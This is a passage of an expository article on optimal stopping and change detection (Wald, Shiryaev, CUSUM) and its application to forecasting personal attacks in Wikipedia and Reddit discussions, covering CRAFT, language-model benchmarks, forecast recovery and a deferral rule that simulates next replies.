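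Wald had earlier argued that the test is efficient, but he ignored overshoot. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) shows that a bound of Wald's type proves the test optimal only up to a gap that depends on how much the overshoot varies. The proof of the full theorem uses a different argument, which assigns a penalty to each observation and each wrong verdict.

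Pricing the decisions also explains why the cut-offs are constant. Money already spent on testing can't be recovered, so it should not affect the decision. The next part will be as informative as any earlier one, and there are always more parts to test. An inspector who thinks a batch is 80% likely to be bad therefore faces the same problem after 5 parts as after 500, and should make the same choice.

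The theorem assumes that the results are independent, that the inspector knows the defect rates of good and bad batches, and that testing can continue for as long as necessary. If the defect rate varies among bad batches, constant boundaries may no longer be best. According to *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016), the best thresholds can become less demanding over time when cases vary in difficulty, when there is a deadline, or when the budget for information is limited. An inspector who is still undecided after testing many parts probably has a hard case, in which further testing will reveal little.

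### Detecting when a machine goes wrong

Unlike a batch, which is good or bad from the start, a machine can run well for weeks and then go wrong. The inspector sees only the parts it makes and must decide when to stop it for repairs. Albert Shiryaev wrote a dissertation on such problems in 1961 under Andrei Kolmogorov, according to a CV published by Academia Europaea. In *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems* (Shiryaev, 1963), the aim is to minimize the average delay in detecting the change for a given probability of a false alarm.

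Let *π* be the probability that the machine has already gone wrong, as distinct from *p*, the probability that an event will eventually occur. An alarm before the machine goes wrong is false and costs *F*. Once the machine has gone wrong, each part made before the alarm costs *c*. At every step, a working machine has the same probability *ρ* of going wrong, however long it has run, so the change time is called memoryless.

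The inspector first raises *π* to *π* + (1 − *π*)*ρ*, because the machine may have gone wrong since the last part, and then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the new part. Suppose the machine makes 5% defective parts when it works and 15% after the change, *ρ* is 0.01 and *π* is 0.20. The first step raises *π* to 0.208. A defective part then raises it to 0.44, while a sound one lowers it to 0.19.

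As with the recursion for the value of waiting, the lowest expected cost from a given position is the smaller of two terms:

*V*(*π*) = min{(1 − *π*)*F*, *cπ* + E[*V*(*π*′)]}.

An alarm now costs *F* if the machine is still working. Waiting costs *c* if the machine has already gone wrong, plus, in either case, the expected cost of continuing from the next value, *π*′. The change time is memoryless, so a working machine is equally likely to go wrong on any day. The parts are independent once the change time is given, so what the next one may reveal depends only on *π*. Since the cost of delay is also constant and the run has no end date, the best decision depends only on *π* and not on the machine's age.

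*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) gives a further argument, which shows that there is a single cut-off. Plotted against *π*, the cost of an alarm is a straight line that falls to zero at *π* = 1. The cost of waiting is a concave curve, meaning one that never bends upwards, and it is still *c* at *π* = 1. A concave curve can lie on or above a straight line only over one unbroken interval. Since that interval includes *π* = 1, an alarm is the cheaper choice exactly when *π* is at least some value *A*. The inspector should therefore stop the machine the first time *π* reaches *A*.

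Calculating the best *A* from the costs usually takes a computer, but choosing an *A* that limits false alarms is easy. When the alarm goes off, *π* is at least *A*, so the probability that the machine is still working is at most 1 − *A*. With a cut-off of 0.95, at most 5% of alarms are false. The share of alarms that are false is one minus precision, not the false alarm rate, because every machine in this model eventually goes wrong.

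Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated measurements whose average shifts by one standard deviation, with a 1% chance of the change at each step.

| Cut-off on *π* | Alarms that came before the change | Average delay (observations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 12.2% | 6.9 |
| 0.90 | 5.9% | 8.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.56% | 13.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.056% | 18.6 |

The share of false alarms is not much more than half the guaranteed maximum, because *π* usually jumps past the cut-off. When the cut-off is already high, making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than five observations to the delay.

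The constant cut-off also performs fairly well outside the exact model. According to *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems*, a cut-off of one minus the tolerated false alarm probability is close to optimal for many other distributions of the change time and for dependent observations. But this result applies in the limit as the tolerated probability approaches zero, so it is less reassuring for a designer who tolerates a false alarm probability of one in five.

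### CUSUM

Shiryaev's rule requires the inspector to know how often machines go wrong, but the cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, does not. CUSUM improved on Walter Shewhart's control charts, which raise an alarm when a single measurement falls outside set limits. Because these charts ignore earlier measurements, they can be very slow to reveal a small change.

CUSUM keeps a running total *W*, to which each part adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. If the total would fall below zero, the inspector resets it to zero:

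*W*ₙ = max{0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + log *L*ₙ}.

In the machine example, a defective part adds 1.10 and a sound one subtracts 0.11. Without the reset, a long good period would build up a large negative total, and it would take many defective parts to cancel it. The alarm goes off when *W* exceeds a constant *b*.

Without a probability for the change time, the inspector cannot calculate what share of alarms will be false. CUSUM's users instead measure the average number of observations from a working machine before a false alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives a guarantee that this average is at least e^*b*, where *b* is the cut-off. Setting *b* to 6.9 gives an average of at least about 1,000 parts.

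If false alarms come at a steady rate of one per 1,000 parts on average, about 63% of fault-free runs of 1,000 parts contain at least one, as do about 95% of runs of 3,000. A factory can check the machine after a false alarm, reset the total and carry on, but a moderator who receives one alert per discussion may care more about how many civil discussions ever cause one.

CUSUM is optimal in a different sense from Shiryaev's rule. Gary Lorden proposed judging a procedure by its worst-case average delay, taken over all possible change times and all possible observations before the change. George Moustakides later proved that, for independent observations, no procedure with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. Halme and Koivunen compared CUSUM with Shiryaev's rule in a simulation, setting both to average 1,000 observations before a false alarm. CUSUM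 did better in the worst case, when the change came at the start, but Shiryaev's rule detected later changes faster.

### When the best cut-off moves

Gapeev and Peskir (2006), in *The Wiener disorder problem with finite horizon*, solved a continuous version of Shiryaev's problem with a fixed end date. The best cut-off on *π* never exceeds the constant that would be best without an end date. It falls over time, reaching *λ*/(*λ* + *c*) at the end date, where *λ* is the rate at which changes occur and a false alarm costs 1.

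A small example shows where this limit comes from. Suppose the inspector must stop the machine by the end date, a false alarm costs 100, each part's delay in stopping a faulty machine costs 1, and *ρ* is 0.01. With one step left, stopping now costs 100(1 − *π*). Waiting costs *π* for the delay plus 99(1 − *π*) for the final stop, because a working machine has a 1% chance of going wrong in the meantime, which would justify the stop. Stopping now is therefore cheaper when *π* is above 0.5. With two steps left, the cut-off is about 0.51, because the next part may be sound and the inspector would still have time to use that information.

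The direction in which the cut-off moves depends on what happens at the end of the run. If the run can instead end without an alarm, and a fault still unnoticed by then adds no further loss, the cut-off rises towards the end because an alarm has little delay left to prevent. With one step left, staying silent has an expected loss of only *π*, so an alarm is worthwhile only when *π* exceeds 100/101, or about 0.99.

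If waiting has no penalty until the deadline, stopping early may never be worthwhile. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) considers statistical tests whose only goal is to detect an effect by a set time. For the average of normally distributed data, the best test never gives a positive result before the deadline and is identical to an ordinary test with a fixed sample size.

The best cut-off can also move because the change time is not memoryless. Shiryaev and Zhitlukhin (2012), in *Optimal stopping problems for a Brownian motion with a disorder*, studied a change that is equally likely at any moment in a fixed interval. If the interval is 100 days, the risk of a change is 1% on the first day. If no change has happened yet, the risk rises to 2% on day 51 and 100% on the last day. Because of this rising risk, the best boundaries for *π* depend on time.

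Halme and Koivunen describe a result by Vincent Poor for cases where the penalty for delay grows exponentially, as when one failure in a power grid sets off others. The procedure with the best worst-case performance still uses a constant threshold, but the inspector applies it to a modified CUSUM total, adding a fixed amount at every step.

A single cut-off on the probability is not enough when some observations are more informative than others. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014), in *Optimal decision-making with time-varying evidence reliability*, studied decisions in which the reliability of the evidence changes over time. The best bound on the decision maker's belief depends on the current reliability, so someone who is 80% sure may need to decide at one moment and wait at another. They found that simpler rules could reduce the rate of reward by more than half. Gapeev and Stoev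 (2017), in *On the sequential testing and quickest change-point detection problems for Gaussian processes*, also found time-dependent boundaries for both Wald's and Shiryaev's problems when the strength of the signal changes in a known way.

Factories often collect measurements only at the end of a shift, although they can stop a machine at any time. Dayanik (2010), in *Wiener Disorder Problem with Observations at Fixed Discrete Time Epochs*, derived the best alarm rule for this case, which depends on the time as well as the odds that the machine has gone wrong. Shortly before each scheduled measurement, the odds needed to justify an alarm rise without limit, so the inspector should always wait for the measurement. Waiting a few more minutes does little harm and brings new information. At the start of a long weekend, the same odds may justify an alarm because the next measurement is days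 away. An alarm can also become optimal in the middle of the weekend, because the probability that the machine has gone wrong keeps rising while no data arrive.

These calculations all require a known model of the observations. Without one, designers can fit time-dependent boundaries to data using methods such as FIRMBOUND.

### Detecting a change and forecasting an event

A fault in Shiryaev's model is permanent, so once the machine has gone wrong, later parts tend to push *π* towards 1, and an alarm is correct however late it comes. By contrast, an accurate forecast of a 65% chance that an argument will end in an attack can still fall to 20% after an apology. When both estimates are exactly right, *p* stays level on average, but *π* rises by an average of (1 − *π*)*ρ* at each step because the machine has had one more chance to fail.

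In the machine problem, a late alarm is still useful, and each step of delay after the change adds *c* to the loss. But an alert meant to prevent an attack is worthless if it arrives after the attack, and the forecaster incurs the whole loss *M* at once.

A higher risk that the event occurs in the next step can therefore favour either waiting or an immediate alarm. In the machine problem it favours waiting, because if the fault has not yet occurred, there is a chance *ρ* that it will occur before the next step and turn a false alarm into a correct one. With *F* = 100 and *c* = 1, waiting is always better than an alarm when *π* is below 0.5 if *ρ* is 0.01, and when *π* is below about 0.67 if *ρ* is 0.02. For a forecaster of attacks, a higher risk of an attack during the wait favours an immediate alarm.

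Some forecasting problems contain a change to detect. A worn bearing may start to vibrate long before it breaks, so an inspector who detects the wear can prevent the breakdown. Halme and Koivunen discuss a related problem in which replacing a part too early costs less the closer the part was to failing, and report that Shiryaev's constant cut-off remains optimal under some conditions. A discussion would resemble the bearing if it passed a point after which it could not recover and the attack usually came some time later.

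## Forecasting personal attacks in online discussions with a fixed cut-off

Programs that forecast personal attacks apply a fixed cut-off to the estimated probability of an attack, rather than looking for a point of no return. Researchers compare these programs on a shared task called Conversations Gone Awry, and the results show how a fixed cut-off performs on discussions that can become tense and then calm down.

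### The discussions and their labels

*Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task with discussions from Wikipedia's talk pages. The researchers wanted discussions that begin politely and end with one participant attacking another. These are hard to find, because only about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial and the talk pages hold roughly 50 million conversations. The researchers used a program that scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 1 to select discussions in which one comment scored at least 0.6 and every earlier comment scored below 0.4. Three crowdworkers then read each candidate, and the researchers kept the 14% that all three judged to end in a personal attack. Crowdworkers also checked that the earlier comments were civil.

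Some topics, such as politics and religion, attract more attacks than others, so a model could score well just by recognizing the topic. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues paired each discussion that derailed with a calm one from the same talk page. In a pair about the article on the Dyatlov Pass incident, the discussion that ended in an insult began with an editor asking why the article left something out and another replying with a sarcastic question. The calm one began with an editor asking whether a newspaper was a reliable source and getting a direct answer. People predict the outcome of such pairs correctly 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

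Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil enlarged the original collection from 1,270 discussions to 4,188 and built another from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. In the Reddit collection, a discussion counts as derailing if a moderator removed a comment for breaking the forum's rule against rudeness and hostility. Each derailing discussion is again paired with a calm one, this time from under the same post. In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025), Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues expanded the Reddit collection from 6,842 discussions to 19,578.

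The two ways of labelling produce different data. In *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021) ran a toxicity detector over both collections and found toxic language before the last comment in 31.9% of the Change My View discussions and 0.1% of the Wikipedia ones. A Change My View discussion can turn nasty and still be labelled calm, either because tempers cooled or because no moderator acted. The Wikipedia filter removed almost all such cases, so the Wikipedia data are unlikely to contain discussions that became tense and recovered, as Kim and colleagues point out.

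In both collections, the last comment determines the label and is withheld from the forecaster, so a correct alarm can come no later than one comment before the attack.

### From one forecast to many

Zhang and colleagues made a single forecast from the opening comment and the first reply. CRAFT, which Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built to handle the unknown horizon, makes a new estimate after every comment. One neural network converts each comment into a list of numbers, and another combines these lists in order, so the estimate depends on the whole discussion so far. Because a few thousand labelled discussions are too few to train such a model from scratch, the researchers first trained it to write replies, using a million unlabelled Wikipedia discussions, and then adapted it to forecasting.

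CRAFT correctly classified 66.5% of the Wikipedia discussions and 63.4% of the Change My View discussions. It predicted about 77% of the attacks in each collection, on average three comments ahead on Wikipedia and four on Change My View. More than half of the correct Wikipedia alarms came at least three hours before the attack. But CRAFT also raised an alarm in 44% of the calm discussions on Wikipedia and 51% of those on Change My View.

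Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil also applied the 2018 method to a moving window, so that it made a forecast after every new comment instead of only once. Its false alarm rate rose from 39.8% to 41.2% on Wikipedia and from 39.5% to 44.6% on Change My View. Applying a simpler word-count model to the whole discussion after each comment raised its false alarm rate from 52% to 58% on Wikipedia but lowered it from 57% to 46% on Change My View, perhaps because the additional text improved its estimates.

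### Training on the last moment only

Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard pointed out that CRAFT's training does not match the way researchers test it. In training, the model sees each discussion once, up to the comment before the last, and learns to predict whether the last comment is an attack. In testing, it makes an estimate after every comment, and the alarm rule treats each estimate as the probability of an attack at any later point. A model trained this way learns how likely the next comment is to be an attack, given that it is the last. This probability differs from both *p* and the risk of waiting, *q*, because during a live discussion nobody knows whether the next comment will be the last.

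This can inflate the estimates. Suppose, for example, that 200 discussions reach a heated exchange. In 100, the next comment is an attack. In 20, one more civil comment ends the discussion. In the other 80, the participants make peace and exchange several more polite comments.

The training data include the heated moment from only 120 of these 200 discussions. The other 80 became polite again, and the data include only their state near the end. The model therefore learns that a heated exchange leads to an attack in 100 out of 120 cases, or 83%. In live discussions, the true rate at that moment is 100 out of 200, or 50%.

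To remedy this, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard also trained on unfinished discussions, using BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of general text. They cut each discussion off at several points and gave every piece the label of the whole discussion. With five pieces per discussion the model raised many false alarms, so they used three and gave the shorter pieces a third of the weight of the longest.

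On the Wikipedia data, this dynamic training led to earlier alarms. 7.5% of correct alarms came at the last moment, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary version of BERT. The F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low, fell by 0.5 points. On Change My View, F1 fell by about 7 points, and accuracy was 56.5%, not much better than guessing.

Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard attribute the failure to noisy labels. If a discussion turns abusive halfway through but is labelled calm, cutting it into three pieces can repeat the contradiction between text and label three times. They also suspect that many attacks have no early signs, and that labelling a friendly opening as the start of an attack therefore teaches the model little. Most later work has kept the original training method. Tran and colleagues call it the most effective one in earlier research, and Yuan, De Kock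 and Leckie (2026) still use it in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*.

### Thirteen models on the same test

For years, researchers tested their models in incompatible ways, and some assumed that the forecaster knew how long a discussion would last. Tran and colleagues therefore tested 13 models with the same procedure, running each five times. The table shows the results for seven of these models on the enlarged Change My View collection.

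| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate | Mean lead (comments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 59.4% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 |
| BERT-base | 65.3% | 64.1% | 70.1% | 39.5% | 4.4 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 68.9% | 67.3% | 73.7% | 36.0% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 68.8% | 73.2% | 33.2% | 4.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.5% | 67.7% | 78.4% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 68.8% | 76.0% | 34.6% | 4.0 |
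| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 69.1% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 |

Gemma2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, had the highest accuracy. It beat CRAFT only because it raised fewer false alarms, since CRAFT caught more attacks. Gemma2 still raised an alarm in about one in three calm discussions. The largest model in the benchmark has 14 billion parameters, so the results do not show what the much larger models of 2026 could do. Kim and colleagues still used Gemma2 as the best available forecaster in 2026.

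According to Yuan and colleagues, the Change My View training discussions have about six comments before the last one. A lead of 3.9 comments therefore puts a typical correct alarm around the third comment, when only half of the comments that precede the attack are available to the forecaster.

The balanced data also make the alarms look more reliable than they would be on most sites. If 5% of discussions derailed and Gemma2 kept the same recall and false alarm rate, it would raise 38 correct alarms and 325 false ones per 1,000 discussions, so about 10% of its alarms would be correct. Its false alarm rate might be lower in practice, because the calm discussions in the test come from posts that also produced an attack and may be more heated than average.

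### Why the best cut-offs exceed 0.5

Tran and colleagues chose each model's cut-off to maximize accuracy on separate validation discussions. Accuracy treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad, so for a single decision with calibrated estimates, the best cut-off would be 0.5. But across five runs of each of the six best models, 28 of the 30 chosen cut-offs exceeded 0.5. The mean cut-off was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.08.

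Without tuning, accuracy fell by 1.3 points for Phi-4 and by 3.6 points for Gemma2. Untuned Gemma2 scored 67.4%, below the 68.1% scored by RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model from 2019. Tran and colleagues note that several earlier papers do not mention tuning, which may explain why published results for the same model differ.

They attribute the high cut-offs to the training mismatch. If a model overestimates the risk in what they call "hard moments", a higher cut-off partly corrects for this. This is plausible, but the cut-offs alone cannot confirm it, because random errors in repeated checks and the value of waiting would also push the best cut-off above 0.5. The 30 cut-offs are also not independent evidence, since they all come from the same validation discussions.

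Gemma2's estimates could be correct despite its false alarm rate of 34.2%. If its cut-off was close to the average of 0.65, that rate is well below the 54% maximum for correct estimates on balanced data. Some of its false alarms may therefore have been accurate forecasts of a danger that later passed.

A higher cut-off can correct for an average overestimate, but it cannot separate heated discussions that will recover from those that will not. In the invented example, the model gives all 200 discussions an 83% chance of a personal attack, so it sends an alert for every discussion at a cut-off of 0.8 and for none at 0.85.

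### Measuring whether a forecast recovers

Under the standard scoring rule, a model's score doesn't change after its estimate first crosses the threshold. A model that later lowers its estimate when people apologize gets the same score as one that doesn't. Tran and colleagues introduced a measure called forecast recovery to distinguish between them.

A recovery occurs when the estimate rises above the cut-off at some point but is back below it at the final estimate, made before the last comment. It is correct if the discussion stays civil and incorrect if an attack follows. The measure is the share of all test discussions with a correct recovery minus the share with an incorrect one. For Gemma2 it is 8.4% − 6.6%, or +1.8 percentage points.

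This number is also a difference between two accuracies. Suppose one judge counts a discussion as predicted to derail if any estimate crossed the cut-off, while another looks only at the final estimate. If the final estimate is above the cut-off, both judges predict an attack. If no estimate ever crossed, both predict a calm ending. They disagree only when the estimate crossed earlier and then fell back, which is exactly when a recovery occurs. The judge who looks at the final estimate is right about the correct recoveries, and the other judge is right about the incorrect ones. Therefore

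recovery = accuracy using the final estimate − accuracy using any crossing.

Gemma2's accuracy would rise from 71.0% to 72.8% if only the final estimate counted. The gain is small because additional missed attacks would offset most of the reduction in false alarms. Gemma2 raises false alarms in 171 of the 500 calm test discussions, and in 84 of these the estimate is back below the cut-off by the end. But the estimate also falls back below the cut-off in 66 of the 500 discussions that end in an attack.

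| Verdict based on | Recall | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any estimate above the cut-off | 76.1% | 34.2% | 71.0% |
| The final estimate only | 62.9% | 17.4% | 72.8% |

Deferring Gemma2's decision to the end of the conversation would therefore eliminate about half of its false alarms but lower its recall by 13 percentage points.

When the horizon is unknown, a live system can't wait for the final estimate, because it can identify that estimate only after the next comment is an attack or the discussion stops, when a warning is useless. If the system instead acts on each new estimate and can't withdraw an alert, it is again following the rule that any threshold crossing counts. Even if it could identify the last comment before an attack, waiting for that comment would give only one comment's warning.

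Yuan and colleagues propose scoring the average of all the estimates in a discussion, so that one brief spike no longer determines the verdict. Like the final estimate, the full average is available only after the discussion ends. A system could use a running average, but this would react more slowly when a discussion suddenly turned hostile.

A high recovery score does not always mean that a model forecasts well. CRAFT has the highest score of the 13 models, at +4.9 points, although it is the least accurate. It raises many false alarms, so it has more of them to withdraw. The score also does not distinguish between a discussion that calmed down and a model that corrected its mistake.

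The recovery score did reveal a weakness that had little effect on accuracy. Tran and colleagues tested a version of Gemma2 that received only the latest comment at each step. Its accuracy fell by 2.3 points, to 68.7%, but its recovery score dropped from +1.8 to −4.7. Under the standard rule, one hostile comment can determine the forecast even after it is no longer in the model's input. If judged by its final estimate, the version without context would be right only 64.0% of the time.

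### Warnings in live discussions

Some tools display the current estimate instead of raising a single alarm. The prototype that Schluger and colleagues showed to Wikipedia administrators ranks live discussions by their latest CRAFT score, so a discussion moves down the list when its score falls relative to the others. This removes the need to choose a moment for the alert, but moderators have to keep checking the list.

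*Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) describes ConvoWizard, a browser extension built on CRAFT that warns participants in Change My View discussions. When a user clicks "reply", the extension displays a warning if the discussion's estimated risk exceeds 0.55. While the user writes, it recalculates the risk every five seconds with the draft included and shows whether the reply would raise or lower the risk.

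Chang and colleagues ran the study with the forum's moderators. In the first phase, volunteers used the extension for 30 days, and 47 of them completed a survey at the end. The second phase was a 60-day randomized experiment, which 14 people finished. For each post, participants were randomly assigned to see the feedback or not. The researchers compared 334 pairs of replies, each pair written by the same person in discussions with the same estimated risk.

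In risky discussions, participants spent 9% longer on their replies when they saw the feedback. The estimated risk of their drafts tended to fall slightly as they wrote, whereas without feedback it tended to rise. CRAFT itself produced these risk scores, so part of the fall may be due to participants learning which words to avoid. One participant reported dropping words such as "you" whether or not they were being confrontational. The study did not measure whether fewer discussions ended in attacks.

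In the survey, 62% of participants (29 of 47) reported false alarms as a common issue, compared with 34% for missed tension. One wrote that the tool "seemed to say everything was in danger of tension". Of the 29, however, 20 had answered "sometimes" and only nine "often" or "very often". The 62% figure is for the feedback on drafts, which compares two estimates and does not depend on the cut-off. When asked about the warning that does use the 0.55 cut-off, 29 participants again reported false alarms at least sometimes.

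Participants judged whether a warning seemed wrong to them, not whether the discussion later ended in an attack, so their answers do not measure the false alarm rate used in the benchmark. The participants were also volunteers interested in civility, so other users might be less patient with mistaken warnings.

False alarms caused problems even though the extension never blocked a reply. One participant kept rewording a reply until the warning disappeared and later thought the result too "wishy-washy" to change anyone's view. Another began ignoring the feedback on drafts because it changed back and forth so often, and suspected that they had missed cases where it would have helped.

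When the survey asked participants to choose up to three improvements that mattered most, 17 chose fewer false alerts and 18 chose catching more of the tense discussions and drafts, so they did not agree that the tool should simply warn less.

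## Deferring the alarm when a discussion may recover

A moderator who doubts a forecast can leave the discussion open and look again later. Kim and colleagues gave a forecasting program the same option. They kept Gemma2's probability estimates and changed only the alarm rule, so the program sometimes waits for another comment even when the estimate is above the cut-off. They designed the rule after studying how people make this decision.

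### How people decide

Nine university students played the forecasting game from the first section, revealing each discussion one comment at a time. The discussions came from Change My View, and half of them ended in an attack. After a warm-up, each student played two scored rounds of ten discussions, at about 13 minutes a round. Students learned after each discussion whether they had been right and could compare total scores after each round. Both rounds drew on the same 84 discussions, but no student saw the same one twice.

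In the second round, the students raised an alarm in 15.6% of the calm discussions, compared with 36.2% for Gemma2 with a fixed cut-off. They caught 55.6% of the attacks, fewer than Gemma2. These figures imply an accuracy of 70%, about the same as Gemma2's.

The sample is small. Nine students made 90 judgments per round, 45 of them about calm discussions, so 15.6% means seven false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 8% to 29%. The students probably did raise fewer false alarms than Gemma2 would, but the experiment can't show whether their true rate is a quarter of Gemma2's or three quarters of it. Kim and colleagues also report that the students improved with experience. False alarms fell from 11 in the first round to seven in the second, and attacks caught rose from 22 to 25, but differences this small could be due to chance.

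Kim and colleagues call this the first human baseline for the task. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, volunteers read only the opening exchanges of two discussions and guessed which one would turn nasty. They were right 72% of the time, but they did not have to decide when to act.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the students simply demanded more evidence before raising an alarm, since a higher cut-off alone can lower both a forecaster's false alarm rate and its recall. Gemma2's estimate averaged 0.61 when a student raised an alarm and 0.72 when Gemma2 raised its own. The researchers conclude that the students were not more cautious in general.

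This comparison is weaker than it looks because Gemma2 can raise an alarm only when its estimate is above its cut-off, while the students never saw that estimate. Anyone who judges tension differently from Gemma2 will sometimes raise an alarm when Gemma2's estimate is low. This lowers the average estimate at their alarms, however much evidence they require.

The next comment lowered Gemma2's estimate after 61% of its own alarms, but after only 24% of the students' alarms. Kim and colleagues infer that people hold back from raising an alarm when they sense that the tension is about to ease.

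Some of this gap would appear even if the students could not anticipate anything. Gemma2 tends to raise alarms when a random error has pushed its estimate up, and the estimate then drops when the error does not recur. The students' alarms don't depend on Gemma2's errors. But a 37-point gap is large, and selective waiting may well explain part of it. A more direct comparison shows a smaller difference. When Gemma2 raised a false alarm and a student waited, the estimate then fell in 78.6% of cases, compared with 71.6% for all of Gemma2's false alarms.

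### Simulating the next reply

The deferral rule works as follows after each comment:

1. Gemma2 estimates the probability that the discussion will end in an attack. If the estimate is not above the cut-off *T*, the program waits, as it would with a fixed cut-off.
2. If the estimate is above *T*, a second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes ten possible next replies.
3. Gemma2 makes a new estimate for the discussion with each of these replies added.
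4. The program counts the calm replies, meaning those after which the new estimate is no longer above *T*. If there are more than seven, the program waits for the real next comment. Otherwise it raises the alarm.

When the real comment arrives, the program starts again from the first step. Seven is the value of a setting that Kim and colleagues call *τ*. At *τ* = 10 the program would never defer, so the rule would be the same as a fixed cut-off. Lower values make it defer more often.

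The method grew out of earlier work on crisis counselling. In *Hanging in the Balance*, Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025) looked for turning points in conversations on a text-message crisis line. Before each counsellor message, their program generated ten possible replies and estimated how likely the person in crisis was to leave before the conversation was finished if sent each one. They called a moment pivotal if the ten estimates varied widely. Counsellors took 102 seconds on average to reply at the most pivotal moments and 95 seconds at the least pivotal, so the moments the program rated as pivotal had some relation to what counsellors found difficult.

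The variance that Nguyen and colleagues compute measures how much the next message could change the forecast, which is one of the two things that determine the value of waiting. The deferral rule uses the count of calm replies, which can be high when the variance is low. For example, if each of the ten simulated replies lowered the estimate from 0.65 to 0.50, the variance would be zero, but the rule would treat this as the strongest possible reason to wait.

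The rule takes little account of the other determinant, the risk of waiting, *q*. Suppose two of the ten simulated replies are attacks and the other eight are calm. The program would wait, even though the simulation puts the risk of an attack in the next comment at 20%. The rule also doesn't use the costs *F* and *M*, so a designer has to account for them when choosing *T* and *τ*.

### Two discussions with the same estimate

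Kim and colleagues describe one discussion in which deferral worked and one in which it failed. The first was about Leonardo DiCaprio's relationships with much younger women. One person asked whether anyone had really tried to police DiCaprio's dating life, and another answered that calling something creepy amounts to calling it unacceptable. A third person then asked, "So what is your opinion?" and followed up by asking whether people shouldn't be allowed to call DiCaprio creepy.

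This question raised the estimate above the cut-off, so a fixed cut-off would have triggered an alarm. But nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the program waited. The real reply lowered the estimate. The third person then explained that they found the other person's view unclear and had asked in good faith, and the discussion stayed civil.

The second discussion was about Christianity. One person argued that humans cannot understand God, and another swore in reply and compared God to a comic-book villain written by too many authors. A third objected that this contributed nothing and said the commenter should address the argument. The estimate rose above the cut-off, but nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the program waited again.

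The second person then restated the point more politely, but ended with "There, that better?" The third said it was not. A moderator removed the next comment for hostility. After the deferral, the estimate never rose above the cut-off again, so the program raised no alarm.

| Comment | DiCaprio: estimate | DiCaprio: calm replies out of 10 | Christianity: estimate | Christianity: calm replies out of 10 |
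|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.35 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 3 (deferral) | 0.65 | 9 | 0.65 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 7 | 0.47 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 9 | 0.53 | 8 |
| Outcome | Stays civil | | Attack | |

When the program deferred, the two discussions had the same estimate and the same number of calm replies. At the cut-off that Kim and colleagues used, no value of *τ* could have made the program wait in one discussion and raise the alarm in the other at that point.

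Kim and colleagues say the simulation of the Christianity discussion was arguably right in a limited sense, because the next reply did lower the estimate. They add that none of the ten simulated replies contained the real reply's sarcasm, which they suspect Gemma2 underestimated.

They also list the ten new estimates for that discussion, which average 0.50. A correct estimate of 0.65 should fall to 0.50 on average only if the next comment might be an attack. By the formula from the section on repeated checks, *p* = *q* + (1 − *q*)E[*p*′], the two numbers are consistent only if *q* is about 0.30. So either there was about a 30% risk that the next comment would be an attack, or the simulated replies were milder than real ones, or 0.65 was too high.

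The first two possibilities are reasons not to wait. The third is plausible, since training only on the last moment of each discussion can inflate the estimates at heated moments. If the estimate was too high, deferral partly corrects Gemma2's mistakes and could reduce false alarms even in discussions where nobody needed to calm down.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed attacks

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on the enlarged Change My View collection and averaged the results over five training runs.

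| Alarm rule | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Precision | Recall | Mean lead (comments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | 70.9% | 34.3% | 69.1% | 76.1% | 3.9 |
| Deferral (*τ* = 7) | 70.9% | 26.7% | 72.1% | 68.4% | 3.8 |
| Random deferral | 69.4% | 30.2% | 70.0% | 69.0% | 3.8 |
| Average of simulated estimates | 70.2% | 36.2% | 68.1% | 76.6% | 4.0 |
| Majority vote of simulated estimates | 70.0% | 36.9% | 67.7% | 76.7% | 4.0 |
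| Higher cut-off, tuned on test data | 70.0% | 26.7% | 71.5% | 66.8% | 3.7 |

Deferral cut the false alarm rate from 34.3% to 26.7% but also lowered recall from 76.1% to 68.4%. In 1,000 test discussions, half of which end in an attack, this means 38 fewer false alarms and 38 or 39 more missed attacks, so accuracy did not change. A site that considers a missed attack worse than a false alarm would be worse off with deferral on data like these.

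Raising the cut-off also reduces false alarms, so deferral should be compared with the higher cut-off in the last row. Kim and colleagues used the test data to find a cut-off with the same false alarm rate as deferral, 26.7%. This cut-off had an accuracy of 70.0% and a recall of 66.8%. Raising the cut-off can therefore achieve the whole reduction in false alarms without any simulation. Deferral adds 0.9 points of accuracy and 1.6 points of recall, or about eight more attacks caught per 1,000 discussions.

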